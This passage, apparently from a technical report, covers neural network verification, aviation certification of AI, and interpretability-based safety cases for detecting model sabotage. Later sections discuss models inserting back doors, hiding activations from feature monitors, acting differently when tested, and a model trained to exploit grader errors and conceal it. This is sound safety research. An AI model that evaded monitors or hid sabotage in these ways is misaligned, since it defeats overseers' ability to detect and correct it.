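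Engineers may not need a network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes how to shrink the tables into a kind of flow chart that merges identical branches and preserves every entry exactly. This is close to Rudin's advice to use a model that people can check instead of explaining one they can't.

### How large a network the tools can handle

Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. The tools proved that the property held in 139 problems and found violations in the other 47. The set includes the property about strong turns on which Reluplex had timed out.

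The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of the properties set for that network. Levy and Perl put the practical ceiling for exact proofs at a few thousand neurons, which is out of date for properties as narrow as these. Each property states that small changes to one photograph, affecting anything from a single pixel to all of them, would not alter its label, so the 18 proofs cover only slightly altered versions of at most 18 photographs.

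The type of network matters as well as its size. Large language models are transformers, and the competition included two tiny transformers for classifying images, with around 70,000 weights each. The winning tool proved 123 of their 200 properties within the 100-second limit for each property. A lower-ranked tool reported proofs of all 200, but the test's designers had removed the images with known violations, so the test would rarely expose a false proof.

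Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. One such classifier in the competition labels only 57% of ordinary test images correctly. For 35% of the images, a verifier could confirm that the label was right and that no disturbance of a given size would change it.

### Proofs and real machines

Most verification methods treat numbers as exact, but the computer running the network rounds them. Rounding matters when an output comes very close to its limit. If a network's true maximum output is exactly 1, rounding might push it slightly above 1, which would violate a limit of 1 but not a limit of 1.5. Engineers should therefore look for proofs with a margin larger than any plausible rounding error.

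The verifier may also use rounded arithmetic. Reluplex did, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It regularly measured the accumulated error and reset its equations when the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct result.

The competition's organisers had to change their rules because of rounding. They used to accept a violation that met the stated conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a violation of it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers check the output by running the network on fixed software. They acknowledge that a borderline case could still come out differently on another machine.

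Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. The organisers marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers created it in two months with Claude Code. A claimed violation is easy to check by running the network, but a claimed proof is usually harder to check. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would make it much less important who or what wrote the verifier.

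### Writing the property down

Before anyone can prove a property, someone has to state it in numbers. For the first ACAS Xu property, "distant" means at least 55,947.691 feet away, and "much slower" means the intruder flies at no more than 60 feet per second while the aircraft flies at 1,145 or more. Even experts can state a property incorrectly, as they did with the one that 35 networks violated for an acceptable reason.

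A network that satisfies one list of properties may fail another. The 2026 competition added 50 monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu networks. These require, roughly, that an output keep moving in one direction as an input grows. The tools found violations of all 50. Some of the properties may have been too strict, but the earlier proofs would not have revealed the violations.

Language is much harder to specify. The closest the competition comes is safeNLP, a test of two small text classifiers. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers took a sentence, generated rewordings with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers. The property holds if the classifier gives the right label to every point in the smallest box containing those lists. Of the 1,080 properties in the test, 418 held and 662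 did not, even though the designers had trained the classifiers to resist such changes.

A proof of this kind is still far from a guarantee about a chatbot. A user's rewording may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a chatbot that recognises the question can still lie.

No comparable specification exists for "do not deceive the user". Writing one would require defining deception as a condition on the numbers entering and leaving the network. But whether a reply deceives depends on what is true and on how the user will interpret it, and a reply can mislead without containing a false sentence. Developers could train a second network to label replies as honest and try to prove that the model's replies always receive that label. Even a successful proof would not show that the model is honest, because the second network might label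 a deceptive reply as honest.

### The authority a proof can support

A proof about a collision-avoidance network could justify using its advice without anyone reviewing each advisory, as long as a separate program checks that the inputs are within the range the proof covers and switches to a fallback when they aren't. Nobody would have to fly for thousands of years to show that the failures ruled out by the proof are rare enough. Regulators might still not accept the proof.

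The proof justifies only letting the network recommend a turn, not letting it fly the aircraft. The sensors may report the wrong distance, or the intruder may turn unexpectedly. In the design that Christensen and colleagues adopt, a pilot must judge whether the network's advice is safe before following it.

The software team can't get a comparable proof for its coding agent. A verifier needs the network's weights, which the team probably doesn't have, and nobody can write "merges only good changes" as a condition on numbers. But the team could use a small network of its own to score each change for risk, and try to prove that the score never falls as a change deletes more customer records. Verifiers already check similar properties for networks that help run databases. With that proof, the team could safely let the score decide which deletions need a person's approval, provided the count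 of deleted records comes from a program the agent can't alter.

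## What aviation regulators ask of a neural network

Regulators need more than proofs of a few properties before they allow a collision-avoidance network on an aircraft. They also want to know what would happen if the network failed and how its developers built it. Since the 1980s, aviation authorities have required more evidence for software that could do more harm, and they are now adapting that system to neural networks.

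### Design assurance levels

Engineers begin with a hazard assessment. They list the aircraft's functions, ask what would happen if each one stopped or gave wrong results, and assign a design assurance level according to the worst effect. The levels follow the same severity classes as the FAA's numerical limits. The software developer must then meet a set of objectives from DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. Someone other than the author must check some of them.

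| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Checked independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The objectives also become stricter. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also take every decision in the code both ways. At Level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

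The software's assurance level depends on the harm a failure could do, even if the software takes no action itself. A pilot in cloud who trusts a wrong altitude reading can fly into a mountain, so the software for an altitude display may be Level A.

According to Levy and Perl, nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software certified under DO-178. But such a record can leave out crashes in which the software met its requirements, as it did in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In both, the software pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor, as it was designed to do. Boeing had also rated an unintended activation in normal flight as only "major". Assurance levels are based on these hazard ratings, so a rating that is too low can make the assurance level too low.

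### Why nobody can trace a network

Under DO-178C, developers break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code for them. They must trace the code back to a requirement and remove or justify any code they can't trace. This comes close to requiring that someone understand the program, because someone can explain why each part is there, which helps them predict what the program will do in a case nobody tested.

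Training breaks this chain. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that the machine develops the low-level design of a trained model, and that engineers cannot trace that design directly to what the system is for. In an ACAS Xu network, for example, no requirement explains the value of any single weight.

The coverage tests are also much less informative for a neural network. The program that runs a network is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions, so a single input can run almost every line of it. A badly trained network run by the same program would get the same score.

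### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed proposal for replacing the missing evidence. Its March 2024 concept paper sorts AI applications into three levels by how much authority they have. EASA (2026) has since described a Level 0 below these.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Have no direct contact with it |
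| 1A | Improves what a person perceives | Decide and act |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Decide and act |
| 2A | Takes actions that help the user reach a goal | Oversee it and can override it |
| 2B | Works with the user towards a shared goal | Oversee it and can override it |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Supervise remotely and can step in |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Take no part |

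*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes Kairós Aeroespacial's cockpit system. The system compares options for the crew, but the pilot decides, so it would probably be Level 1. Letting the software team's agent merge changes overnight would be Level 3.

EASA's demands depend on the AI level and the assurance level. The list of objectives grows from Level 1A to Level 2B. Applicants at every level must assess safety, security and ethics, but EASA expanded its guidance on human factors, such as how the system and its user share a task, mainly while working on Level 2. A higher assurance level makes more objectives compulsory and requires independent checks on some of them.

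EASA treats the two scales as largely independent, so a Level 1A system can still be safety-critical, as with the altitude display. A system that only advises can therefore need substantial evidence.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and the checks on them coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. Suppose a company wants to build a camera system that finds the runway for a pilot who is about to land. It would have to do roughly the following:

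1. Define the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system has to work, such as distances, approach angles, light and weather.
2. Collect images that represent this domain, check their labels, and divide them into three separate sets. The developers use the first to train the network and the second to tune it. They keep the third for testing.
3. Record how they train the network, including its architecture, its error measure and its starting weights, and show that they can reproduce the result.
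4. Test the trained network. They must check that its output is stable throughout the operating domain and that it copes with adverse conditions. They also have to put a limit on how much worse it may do on images it has never seen.
5. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which may mean storing its weights less precisely, and show that the conversion has done no harm.
6. Test the converted network and verify it against the original requirements.

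EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. Assessors judge the network by how it was trained and how it performs on new data, without examining its internal workings.

The limit in step 4, a generalization bound, is among the hardest things EASA asks for. Suppose the network misses the runway in 1% of 100,000 test images. If these are a random sample of what the camera will see in service, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the true rate could exceed the measured one, at 95% confidence, to

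√(ln 20 / (2 × 100,000)) ≈ 0.004

The test therefore supports a miss rate below about 1.4%. But successive frames from one landing look nearly the same, so 100,000 frames from 50 landings are much weaker evidence than the formula assumes. Developers can also try to derive a bound on the error rate from the network's size and training data before testing it. For large networks such bounds are often useless, because a network with enough weights could memorise its training images, and the theory then can't rule out a very high error rate on new ones.

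Christensen and colleagues avoid this problem with their collision-avoidance network because they can compare its output with the right answer at every grid point. The runway system has no table of right answers to compare against. EASA acknowledges that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives.

### What counts as an explanation

EASA also expects developers to provide explanations for two groups. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need technical detail about how inputs affect outputs and where the model performs badly. A pilot needs a short, relevant explanation in time to use it. The technical explanation comes closer to an understanding of the model, because it is meant to show where the model's limits are.

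But EASA does not require a full explanation for approval. It accepts that developers may not always be able to explain a network well enough to meet every objective, and expects them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. Its latest draft treats the operating domain as a "proxy" for tracing, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the draft. Developers who cannot link an output to a rule can at least show that it occurred within the conditions they declared. This is a large concession, because an investigator can use that information to determine whether the evidence applied to that flight, but not why the network went wrong.

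### Where the rules stand

EASA compensates for this weaker evidence by limiting what it will approve. Under the 2024 paper, it would at first accept networks in aircraft only up to Level C if they were trained on labelled examples, and only at Level D if they were trained on unlabelled data. It set these limits because it had little experience with the new guidance and developers did not yet have accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. The collision-avoidance software in today's airliners is Level B, so a network that replaced it would exceed the limit, no matter how many of its properties had been proved.

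The concept papers are not binding, but in 2023 EASA was applying them to individual certification projects through special conditions. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. These rules cover assistance and teaming. *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, by Avionics and Testing Innovations, describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply them to particular areas of aviation. The comment period for the first proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan reported that in September EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published the second proposal.

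In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the draft also allows large language models, but only with strict limits on how critical their tasks can be. The draft excludes artificial general intelligence as impossible to certify at present. At Level 3, a separate oversight system could replace a human monitor.

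The draft would also allow an assurance level one step lower for a system shown to make flying safer overall, except where a failure would be catastrophic. Certification has traditionally given no credit for accidents a system prevents. The change makes sense for a system that warns crews of dangers they now miss. But developers would have to estimate the benefit before the system has much of a record. If they overestimated it, the system would be held to a lower standard of evidence, when the higher standard might have revealed the mistake.

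The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is also late. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. As of October 2026, EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December. The 2025 draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers may not use it if their hazard assessment results in a level higher than Level C. It leaves out human factors and information security, and a study of what reinforcement learning would require is not due until June 2027.

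The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, is less specific. The Air Current describes its approach as incremental and says it treats AI as a tool rather than a human. In its own roadmap, EASA expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050, but the FAA gives no timetable (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). The FAA said it would be directly involved in AI projects, and Urban Air Mobility News reported that the agency planned a policy statement telling applicants to disclose their use of AI early.

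In August 2025 the standards committee presented its draft at an FAA technical meeting. A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), found that people in the industry were still unsure how to certify such systems with confidence. The research ended in September 2024, but the standard's slow progress suggests that the uncertainty has lasted.

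### Runtime assurance

Engineers can also give a network control without understanding it well, if a simpler system can take over in time. In runtime assurance, a monitor tracks the aircraft while a complex controller flies it. When the aircraft gets too close to a limit, the monitor switches control to a simple backup that engineers have verified by conventional means.

Suppose a network is flying a drone that must not cross a fence. The drone is heading for the fence at 20 metres per second, the backup can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and the monitor takes half a second to react. In the worst case, the network accelerates at 4 metres per second squared during that half second. The drone then travels 10.5 metres and reaches 22 metres per second. To stop from that speed, it needs another

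22² / (2 × 4) = 60.5 metres

The monitor must therefore take over at least 71 metres from the fence, plus a margin for wind and sensor error. This calculation doesn't depend on how the network works, because it assumes the network does the worst thing the drone's engines allow. Engineers have to understand only the drone, its sensors, the monitor and the backup. This approach limits performance, since the network can never approach the fence at full speed.

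The same idea works with a human as the complex controller. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a system that predicts the aircraft's path over a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, without having to determine why the pilot did not react. It has saved more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out.

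Aviation rules sometimes allow a lower assurance level for a part if an independent part protects against its failure. EASA's 2024 paper rules out such reductions for items inside the machine-learning part of a system until regulators have more experience, so a developer can't count on a backup to lower the standard for the network itself. The paper also requires developers to plan for monitoring in service, including detection of inputs unlike the training data.

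### When there is nothing safe to fall back on

Runtime assurance fails if no available action is safe. A drone over an empty field can land, but over a crowd it may have nowhere safe to come down. If two aircraft are seconds from colliding, turning the wrong way could kill everyone, and so could doing nothing. Collision avoidance is already the last resort, so engineers can't rely on another system to take over if it fails.

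It also fails if the monitor can't detect that the limit is near. If a camera network misses an obstacle, a monitor that relies on the same camera will probably miss it too, so engineers would need an independent sensor, such as radar. A monitor can track a gradually shrinking distance to a fence, but some harms give no warning, such as an agent sending a customer's password to a stranger in one step.

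Cars have an advantage here because they can usually brake or pull over. The main automotive document on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on two older standards, one for faults in electronic systems and one for systems that are dangerous even when nothing has broken. Like EASA's guidance, it calls for control over training data and monitoring after release, and developers combine their evidence in a safety argument. Carmakers also grade hazards, but they consider how often a situation arises and whether the driver could still prevent the harm.

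The larger difference between cars and aircraft is who approves them. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, whereas the FAA must approve an aircraft's design before anyone may sell the aircraft for normal use. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several cities, while EASA has only draft guidance for giving AI comparable authority over an aircraft.

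### What carries over to general-purpose models

Aviation's approach depends on the network having a fixed function, a bounded operating domain and a frozen version. The software team's agent has none of these by default, but the team can partly provide each one.

To assess the hazards of an agent, a team first has to define the agent's function specifically enough to list the ways it could go wrong. "Writes software" is too broad, but "merges changes to the billing page into the test copy" is specific enough. The team also has to enforce this narrow function through permissions, because otherwise the agent could do things the assessment didn't cover.

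The operating domain is harder to define for a language model. For the runway camera, engineers can list distances and weather conditions and check that their images cover them. Nobody has a comparable list of the instructions and code that a language model might read. The team can limit the agent to certain files and tools, but a comment in one of those files might contain an instruction that no test included.

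The draft SAE and EUROCAE standard excludes models that keep learning in service. A team can often choose a fixed release of a model, but the provider may retire it, and an agent that keeps notes between tasks can change its behaviour while its weights stay the same. A cautious team would treat a new model, or a change to the agent's instructions or stored notes, as a design change that requires at least some new evidence.

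Learning assurance itself carries over poorly to the agent's model. The team did not train the model and can't check the training data, and even the developer could hardly verify that a large part of the internet represents the agent's future work. The process is also meant to find mistakes in learning, and a model that behaved well to avoid correction, as Hubinger fears, could pass a test on unseen data. There is little reason to expect this of a small network that finds runways, so aviation regulators have not had to solve the problem.

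The rule that transfers best is one EASA proposes for AI tools used by aviation organisations. A tool may need no formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on that output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool needs approval at a level that matches the risk. Under this rule, the coding agent needs little evidence of its own while maintainers properly review every change, and much more once it merges changes on its own. EASA also warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding that testers approved most of the dangerous commands it showed them.

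Aviation practice gives little support for trusting a general-purpose agent where a failure would be catastrophic. EASA's 2024 paper and the draft standard both go no higher than Level C, even for small networks with one task and frozen weights. A developer can't cite aviation practice to justify giving a language model more authority than that.

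## Arguing for safety from a model's internals

Once a model can cause a catastrophe, its developer has to argue that it would not, or that someone would stop it in time. A model may recognise behavioural tests, so some researchers hope to base this argument on checking the model's internals for signs of harmful intent.

The fullest published example of such an argument is in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), by Roger Grosse of Anthropic. ASL-4, or AI Safety Level 4, was Anthropic's name for models that might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by acting on their own. Grosse presents the argument as hypothetical, not as company policy, and says that none of the document's proposals fully deals with the risk of sabotage by the model.

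### The chain of claims

Grosse's argument concerns features, the patterns of internal activity that researchers associate with concepts. He singles out "features of high concern", such as one for intending to carry out a harmful plan, and makes five claims about them:

1. The developer can find these features.
2. The model cannot sabotage the company or undermine its oversight without activating at least one of them.
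3. They almost never activate in normal use.
4. Automatic monitoring will notice when one activates, and people will then examine the session in detail.
5. If the features activate more than a handful of times, whether inside the company or among customers, the developer will withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.

If all this were true, a company could let a coding agent merge its own changes even though the agent knew how to hide a back door, because it couldn't hide one without setting off the alarm. The withdrawal rule is a promise the developer can choose to keep, but the other four claims are factual. If the developer were 90% sure of each of those four, and the doubts were unrelated, it would be only 66% sure that all four were true.

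### Finding the features

A language model passes information from layer to layer as long lists of numbers called activations. One number rarely stands for one concept, and the same number might be high for both legal citations and recipes. Researchers suspect that a model represents each concept as a pattern across the whole list, called a direction, and that it fits in more concepts than the list has numbers by using only a few directions at a time.

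Dictionary learning tries to recover these directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network. It might convert 4,000 activations into 32,000 feature values, most of them zero, and then rebuild the original 4,000 from those. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

where *h* is the original list, *ĥ* is the rebuilt one and each *z* is a feature value. The first part penalises errors in rebuilding. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and guess what it represents.

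A guess about what a feature means can be wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, describes a study of the language model BERT in which people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. People can often find a plausible meaning even for an arbitrary direction. So a feature labelled "harmful intent" may really respond to angry wording.

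Rare features are also hard to find reliably. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, and the rare ones vary most. Features of high concern should be rare. Researchers might count a feature as dead if it is active less than 0.01% of the time, and one common repair resets dead features during training. Unless the training examples include plenty of harmful conduct, that repair could erase the feature that the safety argument depends on.

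Some features also fail to activate when they should. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short", because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. A general feature for sabotage might likewise fail to activate on one kind of sabotage.

Conduct the model has never shown is the hardest to rule out from its internals. Dictionary learning finds only features that are active in some of the examples, and if the model has never planned sabotage, there are no examples of it doing so. The developer could tell the model to misbehave, but this produces examples only if the model complies, and nobody wants to deploy a model that attempts a catastrophe on request. The developer could also give it transcripts of sabotage from elsewhere, disturb its activations until it misbehaves, or study a version from before safety training.

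Examples of milder behavior are easier to collect. For instance, a developer might find a feature for deception when a model lies while playing a crooked car salesman, and the same feature might activate when the model vouches for code it has sabotaged. But all these methods assume that a feature found in one setting means the same thing in another. A developer could gather some evidence for that, though probably not enough to be highly confident. Grosse acknowledges that it is difficult to identify reliable features of high concern.

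### Whether sabotage needs the feature

One way for a developer to test a promising feature is steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs and watching what the model does. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, reports that steering with safety-relevant features changed the model's outputs in ways that matched the features' labels. But the paper argues that the mere existence of such features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that researchers need to study when the features activate.

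Steering can show that a feature is sufficient for a behaviour, meaning that activating the feature produces the behaviour. An alarm based on that feature can miss the behaviour unless the feature is necessary, meaning that the behaviour never happens without it. Similarly, petrol and a match are enough to start a fire, but a watchman who checks only for petrol will miss an electrical fire.

Researchers test whether a feature is necessary for a behavior by ablating it, which means setting it to zero while the model runs. They can try this on a test model with a planted flaw, such as a model that adds a back door whenever it sees a certain customer's name. If the model stops adding back doors when they ablate the feature, the feature probably mattered. They should also check that the model can still do its other work, because ablation may simply have damaged it.

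However, ablation shows only that the model did not commit sabotage without this feature in the cases researchers tried, while Grosse's alarm depends on the model never committing sabotage without it. A reader raised this objection in *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a forum discussion of Grosse's post, arguing that some other combination of features might produce sabotage, that the researchers might have missed a relevant feature, or that the cause might not be a feature at all. The reader also expected the evidence to get weaker as models become more capable, since they will have more ways to commit sabotage.

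Another reader replied that ablation could still justify a good deal of confidence if the feature was necessary in every case of misbehaviour across a varied and realistic set of test models, and if the researchers found it without much searching through those cases. This reader would then be more than 80% confident that the alarm would catch any particular attempt. If the developer responded by shutting the model down, the risk would fall to less than a fifth of its original level.

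The condition about searching matters because a long search can succeed by luck. Suppose each irrelevant feature has a 1% chance of seeming necessary in any one test model. A developer who searches a million features can expect one of them to seem necessary in each of three test models by chance.

The same reader doubted that anyone would find a feature that met both conditions. They also worried that the test models might deliberately route all their misbehaviour through one feature to deceive the researchers, though this seemed difficult for models at that level.

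An 80% chance of catching each attempt is useful but much weaker than Grosse's claim. If a model made three attempts, each with a 20% chance of escaping notice, at least one would go unnoticed about half the time.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the kind of test model. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes models that researchers build to display a particular flaw, models whose flaws emerge from realistic training, and worst-case models that make the problem as hard as possible. Models whose flaws emerge from training are the best guide to what sabotage in a real model would look like. Worst-case models are better for testing whether the monitoring can withstand an adversary. Grosse plans such a test, in which a red team tries to build a model that misbehaves in a specific context without being detected.

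His hypothetical developer has only three test models. Another participant in the forum discussion thought that, even if monitoring succeeded on all three, there was naively about a one-third chance that it would fail completely on the real model. That may be somewhat pessimistic, since the formula that gave a 1 in 12 chance of failure after ten successes gives 1 in 5 after three. But either figure is far too high for a catastrophic risk, and both assume that the real model resembles the test models, which Grosse concedes may not be true.

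### False alarms in ordinary use

A feature for harmful plans may also activate when a novelist asks for help with a murder plot. A similar problem would arise with the coding agent, because an agent presumably has to represent back doors to remove them as well as to insert them. Grosse recognises that features may not cleanly separate harmful contexts from harmless ones.

One of the people behind the sketch suggested basing the alarm on a combination of features instead of a single one. For example, the alarm might go off if the feature for a harmful plan is active and the features for attributing thoughts to a fictional character are not. Another option is to monitor circuits, which are groups of features that influence one another.

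This would probably reduce false alarms, but it could introduce misses. Gemini models have sometimes misbehaved after treating their environment as a puzzle or a simulation. An agent that attacked a real server, believing it was part of a story, might activate the features for fiction, and the combined rule would then ignore the attack.

The withdrawal rule leaves very little room for false alarms. Suppose "a handful" means five, and people run 100 million sessions before the developer replaces the model. To have a 95% chance of no more than five false alarms, the developer needs a false-alarm rate below about one in 38 million sessions. By the rule of three, showing this in advance would take about 115 million sessions without a false alarm, which is more than the model would run before being replaced.

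At a more typical rate of one in 1,000 sessions, the developer would get about 100,000 false alarms. If ten sessions involved real sabotage and the monitor caught nine of them, only about one alarm in 11,000 would be real. The developer would then have to either withdraw every model almost immediately or abandon the withdrawal rule and leave staff to find the nine real cases among 100,000 false ones.

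### From the alarm to a response

Even a perfect alarm helps only if people respond correctly and in time. In the forum discussion, a reader pointed out that the argument needs two further claims: that reviewers will recognise serious misbehaviour when they examine a flagged session, and that the developer will stop it before it does harm. A well-hidden back door looks like ordinary code, so a reviewer might dismiss a correct alarm as a false one. The review could also come too late to prevent harm, for example if the agent has already sent a password to a stranger.

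A model might also learn to keep its activations away from the monitored features. Grosse thinks a model could not plausibly do this unless something in training taught it how, but notes that a real safety case would have to justify this claim. One reader proposed an inexpensive test. Researchers could ask Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating its Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, and check whether larger models are better at this.

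The developer must also avoid accidentally teaching the model to evade the monitor. Grosse therefore rules out training objectives that use the features the safety case relies on. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, and a penalty on a feature could similarly stop the monitor from flagging the model's conduct without changing that conduct.

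Grosse would also use steering to find out whether the model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. A reader asked why this mattered if monitoring would catch misbehaviour in real use. One answer is that the developer relies on tests for evidence that the monitoring works. If the model plans sabotage differently when it thinks nobody is testing it, monitoring that caught the sabotage in tests may miss it in real use.

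### Checking an explanation

Interpretability researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The review's basic test of an explanation is whether it makes good predictions about the network's behaviour, which is also what an understanding requirement needs from one. It describes several ways to apply the test:

- Researchers can use the explanation to predict when a component will be active on new inputs, or what will change if they ablate it.
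- They can use it to explain a strange failure, or to design an input that makes the network fail.
- They can replace part of the network with a simple part that they built by hand from the explanation. One group did this for the part of an image classifier that detects curves.
- They can try their method on a small network whose workings they already know because people set its weights by hand.

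The review's strictest standard is that researchers should use an interpretability method on a real task that they did not pick to suit it, and compare it fairly with the alternatives. As of January 2025, these methods had not been consistently useful in such comparisons. How they have done since then is an empirical question, but the standard is the right one for a safety case. If simply reading the agent's outputs catches as many back doors, a more complicated argument from its internals adds little.

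An explanation can pass some of these tests and still be incomplete. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, a much simpler task than writing software. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. A third team later found both incomplete and proposed a broader one.

Barez and colleagues warn that such gaps can create false confidence. If researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and find no mechanism for deception, the mechanism may be in the other 70%. An autoencoder adds another gap, because it may rebuild the activations accurately without working the way the model does. Researchers should therefore specify what they searched, as in "We found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores." A reviewer can assess that claim, whereas "the model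 contains no deception circuit" goes well beyond the evidence.

### Less demanding uses of the same evidence

Grosse's argument asks a lot of internal evidence because it treats silence from the monitor as proof of good conduct. A developer could give the same evidence a smaller role. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden inclination to commit sabotage, and a scan of a model's internals raises an alarm for 80% of these flawed models and for 5% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 models, the results would be:

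| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 80 | 20 |
| Sound models | 495 | 9,405 |

An alarm raises the probability that a model is flawed from 1% to about 14%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.21%.

If the scan alone has to justify giving a model authority, its miss rate matters most. To reduce the remaining risk to one in 10,000, the scan could miss only about 1% of flawed models. To demonstrate that, it would have to catch every one of about 300 realistic flawed models. Catching three out of three, as in Grosse's sketch, rules out only miss rates above 63%.

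The scan could instead be one piece of evidence among several. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats interpretability this way, alongside evidence such as records from actual use, and would judge all of it by criteria that include coverage and independence. Independence makes a large difference. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30% of flawed models and the scan misses 20%. If the misses are unrelated, only 6% of flawed models get past both. But if the tests also miss every model the scan misses, 20% get past both. The misses could well overlap if the developer tuned both methods on the same test models.

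Developers have found it hard to argue for safety from a model's internals in practice. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes the speaker's earlier hope of basing a safety case on three largely independent arguments, one of which might have drawn on interpretability. The speaker no longer considers that plan very workable. Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk used no interpretability, according to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*.

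The scan can make many more errors and still be useful as a search tool. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the long-term goal of interpretability to a highly accurate MRI scan. Doctors often follow up a suspicious scan with other tests, and researchers could do the same with a suspicious feature. In the example, they would investigate about seven models for each flawed one they found. The false alarms would take up their time, but the missed flaws would do no extra harm as long as nobody treated a clean scan as evidence of safety.

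Some researchers have hoped to get reassurance from "enumerative safety", which means listing all of a model's features and inspecting the ones related to dangerous abilities or intentions. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) noted that researchers had found several safety-relevant features but had not yet identified the circuits that use them to produce behaviour. A developer would also have trouble showing that a list was complete, because autoencoders trained on the same data can find quite different features.

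The scan could also serve as a veto, so that an alarm blocks a level of authority but a pass is no reason to grant it. A mistaken pass then can't justify any authority, though people might still relax their other checks because of it. The drawback is false alarms, since 86% of the blocked models in the example would be sound. That would be tolerable for overnight merging, because maintainers could keep approving the agent's changes by hand. It would be harder to accept if blocking the model meant withholding an urgent security fix.

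Developers facing a veto may also be tempted to retrain a model until the alarm stops. If each retrained version is still flawed and has a 20% chance of passing the scan, there is about a two-thirds chance that at least one of five versions will pass. A better rule would require the developer to find out what caused the alarm, predict from that explanation how the model will behave in new cases, and check those predictions before anyone lifts the veto. The software team can't run such a scan itself without the model's weights, but it could ask the provider for the results, including alarms on unreleased versions.

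## How well evidence from inside models has done in tests

If a provider tells the software team that a scan of its model's internals found nothing wrong, the team needs to know how often such scans are right. Researchers can measure this only when they already know whether a model has a flaw, so they usually plant one and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it.

### Blind audits by people

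In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the errors of the systems that graded its answers and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model and three found the objective, as *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The successful teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it.

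This suggests that auditors need more access than a customer has, but it doesn't show that seeing the model's internals is what helped, since the training data also contained clues. There were also only four teams, so even if access had no effect, there was a one in four chance that the one team that failed would be the team with the least access.

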